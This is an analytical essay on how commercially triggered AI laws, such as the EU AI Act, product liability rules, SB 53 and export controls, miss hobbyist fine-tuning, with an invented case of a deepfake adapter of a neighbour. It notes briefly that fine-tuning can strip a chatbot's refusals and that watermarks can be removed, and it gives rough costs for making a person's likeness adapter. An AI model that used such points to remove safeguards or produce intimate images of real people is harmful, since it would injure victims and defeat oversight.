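# AI rules that bind only commercial actors, and the hobbyist fine-tuning they miss

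## How community fine-tuning works and what ties a rule to commerce

In community fine-tuning, people take an AI model that a company has published, train it further to change its behaviour, and share the result, usually for free. The practice grew quickly after August 2022, when an image generator that could make photorealistic pictures became free to download. Researchers, artists, small firms and hobbyists do it. Much of this work is harmless, but the technique that teaches a model a painter's style can also teach it a real person's face and body. Similar methods can undo the training that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests.

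Governments and companies have built most of their controls on AI around businesses. Licensing rules apply to applicants, consumer laws to sellers, and app store rules to developers who have signed the store's terms. Someone who modifies a model at home and gives it away may be none of these. How much that matters depends on what such people can do, how many of them there are, and whether anyone else can be held responsible for the results.

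### The files and what people do to them

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or a picture. A model is closed if the company that built it keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests to it. It is open-weight if the company publishes the file so that anyone can download, run and change it. Calling a model open source normally also requires disclosure about its training data.

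Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Hobbyists avoid that expense by starting from a finished model, called the base model, and giving it a much shorter round of training on a small set of new data, such as a few hundred legal letters or a collection of stories in one dialect. This training adjusts the model's weights until its output resembles the new examples. The resulting model is called a fine-tune. In a full fine-tune, every weight may change, and the resulting file is as large as the original.

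A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) has a similar effect with a far smaller file. The weights of a model sit in large tables, or matrices. The hobbyist leaves a matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product corrects it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together hold 131,072, less than 1% of that. The adapter works only when a user loads it with the base model it fits, and the user can switch it off again. Adapters have become the normal way to customise image generators. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), which maps part of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows their share of modified versions rising from about half for an early image generator. An adapter contains none of the base model's weights, which may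 matter for any rule addressed to people who supply "a model".

A merge combines two fine-tunes of the same base model without any training. The simplest version averages them number by number: W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where α sets the mix. This runs on consumer hardware. Merges make up roughly 30% of the entries on a Hugging Face leaderboard for language models, according to *Model Merging* (2026). In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that merged models of every kind accounted for only 1.3% of downloads in 2025, down from 3.8% in 2023.

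A compressed, or quantized, copy stores each weight with less precision. A model with 7 billion weights fills about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which an ordinary laptop can hold, with some loss of quality. In the same records, compressed copies rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Most people still work with small models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, while a few very large models raised the average to about 20 billion.

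### Why the maker cannot recall or watch a model

Every request to a closed model passes through the company's servers, so the company can log the request, refuse it, suspend the customer or replace the model overnight. An open-weight model runs on the user's machine and needs no connection to its maker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a model is released, its maker cannot see who uses it, detect a pattern of abuse, trace an incident to its source or make anyone install a corrected version. Users can also remove the hidden marks that identify a picture as AI-generated.

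The maker also cannot take the file back. A website can delete its own copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but motivated people find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public, so its research priorities include tools to trace the origin of harmful models already in circulation.

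### From developer to user

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) maps the supply chain for sexual deepfake videos and gives a rough number for each stage.

| Link in the chain | What it does | Rough number of actors |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the base model and publishes its weights | Tens |
| Model hub | Hosts base models and the versions people make from them | Tens |
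| Modifier | Makes fine-tunes and adapters and uploads them | Thousands |
| Application builder | Puts a modified model behind a website or app that takes no skill to use | Hundreds |
| User | Makes the pictures or videos | Millions |

The numbers give only the order of magnitude of one kind of abuse, and they don't cover everyone who modifies models. Modifiers also download each other's work, change it and upload it again, so the chain loops. A person with some technical skill can bypass application builders by downloading a model from a hub and running it at home.

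A count from Civitai, a hub best known for image models, is consistent with the "thousands". In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) found that 2,804 users had uploaded more than 34,000 models labelled "celebrity" there. One user had uploaded 975, while 1,397 users, almost half, had shared exactly one. An authority that went after the busiest accounts could therefore remove many files and still leave most uploaders untouched. The count also excludes people who share files privately.

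A redistributor often comes between the modifier and the user, repackaging someone else's model into formats that run on ordinary computers. Redistributors may determine how widely a model spreads without training anything themselves. Longpre and colleagues describe them as a new layer in the trade and attribute over 22% of recent downloads to three such groups.

The same study shows that companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of users with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Downloads are a proxy for use, and some unaffiliated users may be paid for their work, since a freelancer or a small firm can use a personal account. Even so, a rule that covered every company on the hub would miss a large part of what people download there.

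A fine-tuned model can in principle be traced back to its parent, the model it was made from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reconstructed family trees linking fine-tunes to their parents. But these trees depend largely on what uploaders choose to record. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that fewer than 30% of models on the site name their parent and more than half have no documentation page.

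### Why the law treats hobbyists gently

The freedom to modify a model is the main reason to publish one. Some safety research needs direct access to the weights, because scientists have to look inside a model to learn how it arrives at an answer. A clinic or a lawyer can run a model on the premises and keep confidential records off anyone else's server. Speakers of minority languages can adapt a model that its developer never tuned for them. Artists build and trade adapters for particular styles. Small firms can compete using products they could not otherwise have afforded to build, which spreads control over the technology more widely.

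Tse and colleagues list many such benefits, and some of the group have an interest in doing so, because their framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists much the same benefits, but with a condition. For models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

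Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that the companies that build base models lack both the capacity and the specialist knowledge to adapt them to every use, so society gets many of the benefits only if others do the adapting. These developers range from individuals to large corporations, and the same paperwork is a far greater burden on an individual. But benign and harmful uses look alike technically. Adapters for a watercolour style, the hobbyist's own face and somebody else's face are the same sort of file, made with the same training steps.

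### An adapter of the neighbour

An invented case will help test the rules. An anonymous hobbyist collects photographs of a neighbour from social media and trains a LoRA adapter on them, so that an open-weight image generator can show the neighbour in any scene. The hobbyist shares the adapter for free on a model hub. Strangers download it and use it to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

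Kamachee and colleagues note that since late 2022 a handful of ordinary pictures has been enough to personalise an image generator, which widened the pool of possible victims from celebrities to anyone with a few photographs online. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nudes on the anonymous forum 4chan, found that requests for images of non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities nearly three to one. However, the sexual fine-tunes that people shared on the forum were overwhelmingly of female celebrities, so private individuals seem to be harmed more often by single images made to order than by shared fine-tunes. The law has to deal with both, but shared fine-tunes are the harder case, because people can keep using them to make new images after the maker has lost interest.

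### Four commercial triggers

A commercial trigger is a condition that limits a rule to business activity. Four such triggers recur, and the neighbour's adapter meets almost none of them.

The plainest tie to commerce is payment, through a sale, a subscription or a fee per picture. The adapter has no price, but a hub may still reward people for uploads. Hawkins and colleagues point out that Civitai has a way of paying creators, called Buzz, so the same file could earn its creator income on one site and nothing on another.

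Other rules apply only to supply in the course of business, whether or not the supplier charges. A company that gives a model away to attract customers supplies it in the course of business. A person who shares one as a pastime generally does not, and the case is clear if they want neither money nor clients. It is harder to classify people who accept donations, or a freelancer who posts free adapters as advertising.

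A size threshold exempts anyone below a certain revenue or a certain amount of computing. Laws measure computing as the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A FLOP threshold doesn't mention commerce, but a high one has the same effect as a rule that does, since only a well-funded organisation can pay for a training run of that size and an adapter takes a tiny fraction of that computing. Under the EU's AI Act, a modified general-purpose model can count as a new model, which gives whoever modified it duties of their own, but Williams and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the EU's AI Office expected those duties to apply to very few modifiers.

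The remaining trigger, which requires no statute, is a contract with an intermediary that can cut someone off, such as a card company, cloud host or app store. Nudifier websites, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, depend heavily on such firms. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an audit of 85 of these sites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and Google provided the sign-in for 53. It also describes a deepfake pornography site with more than 650,000 users that closed in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. But the person tormenting the neighbour takes no payments and rents no server. The only apparent contract is the hub's terms of use, under which the hub can at most delete the file and close an account that took minutes to open.

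### Two gaps

People who say that hobbyists escape regulation may mean one of two things. The first is an exemption gap, where the rule's text leaves hobbyists out because they sell nothing, run no business or fall below the threshold. Legislatures often intended this, for the reasons above. The second is an enforcement gap, where the rule covers hobbyists but there is no identifiable or solvent person to enforce it against.

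Arkansas's Act 827, of April 2025, illustrates the difference. In the passage that Kamachee and colleagues quote, the state's attorney general may sue "a provider or developer of image generation technology" that lacked reasonable safeguards against deepfakes. That passage does not make price or turnover a condition. If a court decided that the maker of an adapter is a developer, there would be no exemption gap, but the attorney general would still know the maker only by a username. The neighbour would have the same problem, even if the maker lived across the street. If an investigation did identify the maker, that person might have no money to pay damages. A criminal penalty would not depend on the offender's savings, but the state would still have to find the offender.

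The two gaps need different remedies. A legislature can close an exemption gap by redrafting the rule, for instance by deleting the words "in the course of business". Closing an enforcement gap requires either a way to identify uploaders or a rule that places the duty on someone else. Redrafting alone may even do harm, because the new obligations would burden modifiers who publish under their own names, such as university groups and small-language projects, while anonymous uploaders carried on as before.

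Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and put legal duties on the developers of base models. They would regulate modifiers directly only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They concede that a regulator with power only over developers may have no direct way to step in when the developers' precautions fail. The plan is attractive because developers and hubs number in the tens, and most have a registered name, staff and assets. But a developer or hub can't know in advance which of its users is making the neighbour's adapter, so whatever it does to stop that adapter will also burden some people who are adapting models for ordinary reasons.

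## Licensing laws and compute contracts

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the person or company that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and supplies it. Whether a hobbyist who makes an adapter is a provider depends on two definitions in Article 3. Placing a system or model on the market means making it available there for the first time, and making it available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". The definition covers free as well as paid supply, so the hobbyist falls outside it only because their activity isn't commercial.

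The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the duties for high-risk systems and reducing paperwork for small firms. It did not change the definitions that exclude hobbyists, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### When free supply is commercial

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, for the meaning of "placing on the market". Under the 2022 edition, supply is commercial when it happens in a business-related context. Authorities judge this case by case, based on how regularly someone supplies the product, the type of product and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supply by hobbyists should not normally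 count as commercial.

Someone who shares an adapter or two probably doesn't count as commercial under that test. The Civitai user with 975 "celebrity" uploads is harder to classify, since regular supply suggests commercial activity even when every file is free. Tips add little evidence of commerce, because *Deepfakes on Demand* found that all the celebrity models in its data had together earned only about $1,500 in tips.

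The commercial condition still applies when someone uploads a model to a public hub. The Commission's guidelines list the first upload for direct download as an example of placing a model on the market, which taken alone would cover every uploader. But they add that the examples need to be read together with the Act's definitions, which include that condition. The guidelines also treat the uploader, not the hub, as the provider. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

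The strangers who download the adapter and make pictures with it fall outside the rules for a different reason. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. Article 2(10) repeats the exclusion for individuals whose activity is "purely" personal and non-professional. Someone who makes fake nudes of a neighbour at home and keeps them fits both wordings. If they post them on a public forum, they still aren't a professional, though a court might hesitate to call the activity purely personal.

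A person can also become a provider by putting an AI system into service. The definition of that term has no commercial condition and includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Read literally, this could cover a hobbyist who combines a base model and the adapter into a working image generator and runs it at home. That reading is awkward, because the Act would then exempt private people from a user's duties but give them a manufacturer's. It would also leave out a person who shares only the adapter, a component that does nothing until somebody loads it into a system. Training the adapter is outside the Act in any case, since Article 2(8) excludes development work before a release.

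By contrast, a company that puts the same adapter behind a paid website supplies a system commercially, so it is an ordinary provider. If a company builds a high-risk product, such as a recruitment tool, from free components, the amended Article 25 requires written agreements with its suppliers, except those that publish their components under an open-source licence.

### The open-source exemption and its limits

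Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the EU AI Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 lists banned practices and since 2026 has included tools for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Article 50 sets transparency duties, including the duty to mark AI-generated pictures as artificial. Image generators fall under Article 50 whatever their licence, so the exemption covers much less of their use than it first appears to.

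The Act has a separate exemption for openly licensed general-purpose models. Their providers do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for firms that build on the models, and providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because releasing the weights reveals little about either. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

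A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A developer who forbids modification to prevent abuse therefore loses the exemption, although the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. A licence for non-commercial use only also disqualifies a model. This rarely hurts hobbyists, since a person who supplies nothing commercially does not need the exemption, but it is an odd result because they may choose such a licence precisely to stop anyone profiting from their work.

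Recital 103, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles and that courts use to interpret it, explains what the EU means by "free". A component that its maker sells or otherwise monetises loses the exemption, but putting it on an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, a provider monetises a model if it charges commercial users but lets academics use it free, or if it hosts the model only on a website that serves paid advertisements. Optional paid support and transactions between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of business, do not count.

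By the same reasoning, a voluntary tip is probably harmless, because nobody has to pay it to get the file. A hub that runs advertisements is harder to judge. The Commission's example concerns a provider that hosts the model exclusively on its own platform, whereas a hobbyist who uploads to somebody else's site may receive none of the advertising income.

### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when a fine-tune counts as a new model with a new provider, so the Commission set a compute-based criterion in its guidelines.

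The Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model is that its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and that it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold reflects commercial practice. The Commission's earlier list of comparison models included several trained with less compute, but non-commercial groups had trained those purely for research, and the Commission judged them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

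Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than one third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a difference. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead compares the modification's compute with one third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other.

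The Commission chose a fraction so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (weights), N, multiplied by the number of training examples, D. A full fine-tune leaves N unchanged, so it cancels out:

C(modification) / C(original) ≈ kND₁ / kND₀ = D₁ / D₀

Here D₀ is the amount of data in the original training, D₁ is the amount in the modification, and k is a constant. A modifier therefore has to train on about a third as much data as the original developer did. Twenty photographs shown to an image generator a hundred times each make 2,000 examples, while the original developer used hundreds of millions of pictures or more. An adapter needs less computing per example than this formula implies, because most of the weights stay frozen.

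When a modifier becomes a provider, its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the European Commission and take on all the safety duties. The guidelines describe the criterion as mainly forward-looking, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

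Compute is a poor measure of some kinds of change to a model. Merging models involves no training, so it uses almost no compute, however differently the merged model behaves. A short fine-tune that removes a model's refusals may change its risk greatly while adding little compute. The guidelines make risk part of the underlying question, so the Commission could argue that whoever makes such a change is a provider despite the small amount of compute. But it calls the one-third figure a criterion that people can check for themselves, and departing from it would surprise those who had relied on it.

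### How far below the thresholds an adapter falls

According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, a hobbyist can make an adapter of a person with about 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. An assumed ceiling for such a card is 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Fifteen minutes is 900 seconds, so the whole job takes at most

1.5 × 10¹⁴ × 900 = 1.35 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The table compares this with the legal thresholds, including the 10²⁶ FLOP that California and New York use.

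| Threshold (FLOP) | Legal effect | 15-minute jobs needed to reach it | Time on one such card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²² (one third of 10²³) | EU: lowest point at which a modifier becomes a provider | 250,000 | 7 years |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumption of systemic risk | 74 million | 2,100 years |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York: frontier model | 740 million | 21,000 years |

The inputs are rough because the study did not train any adapters. It took the number of images from uploaders' descriptions and guidance on Civitai, and the time and memory from online tutorials. Some of the most popular models had used around 200 images. But better figures would not close the gap, since even a ten-hour job on the same card would fall short of the lowest threshold by a factor of about 6,000. If each of the 34,439 "celebrity" models on Civitai had taken 15 minutes, together they would have used about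 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a seventh of what a single modifier needs to become a provider.

Eight such cards running without a break for a year would cross the lowest EU threshold, so money is the practical barrier. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists one rental company's October 2026 prices for graphics cards, starting at $0.97 an hour. At that price and the speed assumed above, training an adapter would cost about 24 cents and reaching the threshold about $60,000, which a small company might spend on a product. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would cost around $180 million.

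### American laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish information about them and report serious safety incidents to the state, but it does not require a licence. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

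SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ total, but it decides who is a frontier developer by the computing that person has used or intends to use. The hobbyist uses only 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, since the original developer did the rest of the computing, and so is not a frontier developer. The law is also concerned with larger harms, and a catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could therefore comply in full without considering what its model might do to the neighbour.

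New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended version instead largely follows California's law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

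An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with fine-tuning directly. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have counted as its developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Below either threshold, the modified model would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Many supporters of open-weight models objected that no company could be responsible for what strangers did to a model after its weights were published. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it did not cover smaller models that could be just as dangerous.

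The federal government has focused on the period before a model's release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

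No check before release can reach a hobbyist who starts work after the model is out. The Anthropic episode also depended on the company's control over its own models, and the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it releases the weights.

### Renting a graphics card

Someone who doesn't own a suitable graphics card can rent one from a cloud company by agreeing to its terms of use. These terms normally forbid illegal activity and let the company close an account. They have no revenue or FLOP threshold, so they apply equally to a customer who spends 24 cents and one who spends millions. In principle, that makes them better suited to regulating hobbyists than any of the statutes.

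The cloud company holds the customer's account and payment details and a record of which machine the customer rented and for how long, but it does not ordinarily inspect what runs on the machine. Clinics or law firms with confidential records would leave if it did. The company therefore can't easily tell whether fifteen minutes on one GPU went to an adapter of the neighbour or a student's coursework. The finished adapter need not carry any mark of the machine that trained it, so an investigator who finds it on a hub may not know which cloud company to ask.

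A hub that trains adapters for its users, as Civitai has done for payment in Buzz, has far more information. The user uploads the pictures, so the hub can screen them before training and can later link the adapter to an account. It could refuse photographs of a famous actor, but it would not recognise the user's neighbour, and it could not tell from 20 holiday photographs whether the person in them had agreed. The hub could demand proof of consent for every real face, with some inconvenience to people making adapters of themselves, but a user who did not want to provide it could train at home.

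### Identity checks for cloud customers

Identity checks would help with the enforcement gap by attaching a real name to a rented machine. BIS, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed them in January 2024. American companies that rent out computing, and their foreign resellers, would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. A hobbyist could not have avoided the check by using a free trial, because the proposal counted even free and trial offers as cloud products, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024).

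The proposal addressed foreign threats to national security. It would not have covered an American renting a graphics card from an American company, and its separate provisions on AI training concerned large models that could assist cyberattacks.

The proposal does not seem to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, listed it as not yet enacted in a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 blog post, treats a final rule as still to come, but this is weak evidence because the company sells identity checks and would profit from the rule.

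In January 2026 BIS did require identity checks for a much smaller group, as a condition of certain licences to export advanced chips. The recipient has to screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter has to list remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are based, in any of eight countries, including China and Russia. Neither duty covers someone who rents a single card in Europe or the United States.

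### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and it confirmed that opinion in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore use them over the internet in a third country. A new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, limits this remote access. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop remote arrangements from getting around the existing restrictions on shipping chips.

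Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already provided such computing have 90 days to obtain a licence. Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation.

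The home card assumed earlier performs 150 trillion operations a second. At 16 bits each, that makes 2,400 units, so reaching the threshold would take 5,000 such cards. Together they could train 20,000 adapters of real people every hour. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid it by dividing work among connected sites. This provision matters a good deal to a Chinese AI company but doesn't affect the hobbyist.

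The same rule removed an export classification that the previous administration had created for model weights in January 2025. This did not affect community fine-tuning, because the classification had never covered weights that their developers had published.

Congress may go further with the *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House bill that would allow controls on a foreign person's network access to a restricted item located elsewhere. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, and sent it to the Senate, where the banking committee had not yet acted when the law firm Latham & Watkins described it. The bill was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). It would not cover a person who trains an adapter on a graphics card under their own desk, because that involves no remote access.

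When someone fine-tunes a model at home, cloud companies and chip exporters have nothing to report. The owner may have bought the graphics card for video games and downloaded the base model years earlier. The first outsider who could notice the adapter is the model-hosting hub that receives it, and if the maker shares it privately, there may be none.

### Regulating the source of the capability

Supporters of computing thresholds can answer that all this misses the purpose of a threshold, which is to catch the source of a capability rather than each copy of it. The image generator's ability to draw skin, light and posture came from the developer's training of the base model, not from the adapter's 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A regulator who supervises that developer influences everything that people later make from the model. This approach also leaves far fewer models to supervise. The Stack's *Not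 sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above the EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold, with another 126 possibly above it. An office can supervise a few hundred models, but not the 1.86 million on Hugging Face that Laufer and colleagues studied.

The reply is convincing when a dangerous ability comes mainly from the original training. Expert help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is an example, if no small fine-tune could add it to a weaker model. The developer can test for the ability before release and keep the weights private if the danger is too great. In that case, exempting hobbyists adds little risk, because regulators can act before any hobbyist has the weights. How far capability comes from the base model is a technical question, discussed with the safeguards that developers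 build in before release.

It also requires the source to be above the threshold, which is uncertain for image generators. The developers of the free image generator released in August 2022 reported about 150,000 hours of training on a common data-centre card. At a third of the card's rated speed, that is about 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, below the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. Even above the threshold, providers of general-purpose models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a model recalled from the market, but a recall doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded.

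Regulating the original developer helps only if the developer's duties address the harm in question. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model without systemic risk must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, none of which stops anyone from training the model on a neighbour's face. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address catastrophic risks, so the duties they impose on developers would not protect the neighbour either.

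In a deepfake of a private person, the base model provides the ability to make realistic pictures of people, which has many harmless uses, and the adapter provides the particular person's likeness. Even a thorough examination of the base model before release would not reveal that person. To cover such a case through the developer, a law would have to require the developer to take precautions against what other people add later. SB 1047 would have done that for catastrophic harm from the largest models, but no threshold law described here does it for intimate images.

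## Product liability when the software is free

Threshold laws supervise developers in advance, whereas compensation law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury afterwards. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that the defendant was careless. Under strict product liability, they have to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If a kettle's faulty wiring burns someone, for example, the manufacturer has to pay compensation even if it took every reasonable care.

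The EU's previous product liability rules dated from 1985, and lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) establishes that it does, whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The new rules cover products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, a start date that *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moved one day earlier. The 1985 rules still govern anything that reached the market before then, including the image generator of August 2022 and its many successors.

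An EU directive binds governments, which must pass national laws to implement it, so a victim cannot sue a company on the directive alone. In late summer 2026, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, listed three member states that had passed theirs (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and five with no visible progress. Germany published its law on October 27, according to the Austrian blog post *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), bringing the total to at least four of 27. Austria had no government bill before parliament on December 4. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on January 1, 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline.

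### What counts as commercial

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". An adapter whose licence forbids some uses may not qualify as open source, but its maker can still escape liability by proving that they did not place it on the market. Placing on the market has the same commercial condition here as in the AI Act.

Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does taking personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free app that collects its users' contacts for advertising is a commercial product. A hub may also collect data from people who download a hobbyist's adapter, but the hobbyist doesn't receive it, so this probably doesn't make the hobbyist a trader.

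Supply can be commercial even if the supplier takes neither money nor data. Januschewsky, a software developer, does not expect the exclusion to cover a free tool on a company's website, but is not sure. The exclusion probably does not cover a company's free open-weight model either. Non-profit organisations normally fall outside the rules, and uploading to an open repository does not by itself count as commercial, much as under the AI Act.

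### Modifiers and companies that use free parts

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules define "substantial" for that product, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. This test has no computing threshold. A company could therefore become a manufacturer by selling a model changed with a 24-cent adapter, even though the computing used is far below the one-third criterion in the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act.

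A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. Read literally, this could leave the developer responsible for every fine-tune. One recital points the other way. Under it, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But an open licence gives written permission to modify the model. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet had a case on this.

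If a company builds a volunteer's free component into a commercial product, a person injured by a defect in that component can sue the company. They cannot use the directive against the volunteer, who never placed anything on the market. For the same reason, the company cannot use the directive to recover the money from the volunteer, which gives it an incentive to test what it takes from a hub.

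### Which harms qualify

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Personal injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, which a recital describes as certified damage that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. An invasion of privacy is not enough on its own.

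If the pictures humiliate the neighbour without causing illness, the neighbour therefore has no claim under the directive. If a doctor diagnoses depression that the pictures caused, the neighbour can claim for treatment and lost earnings, plus pain and suffering where national law allows it. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Germany's draft allowed damages for pain and suffering under general civil law, while the Dutch draft did not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm.

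The neighbour also has to show that a product did the damage. The directive does not cover information, such as the content of media files, and a fake nude is a media file. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a similar claim under the old rules, holding that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader of the Austrian newspaper *Krone* had suffered a skin reaction after following its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the column should have said minutes. It is unclear whether a court would treat an image generator the same way, because the software itself makes the picture and, under the directive, software can do damage "through its execution".

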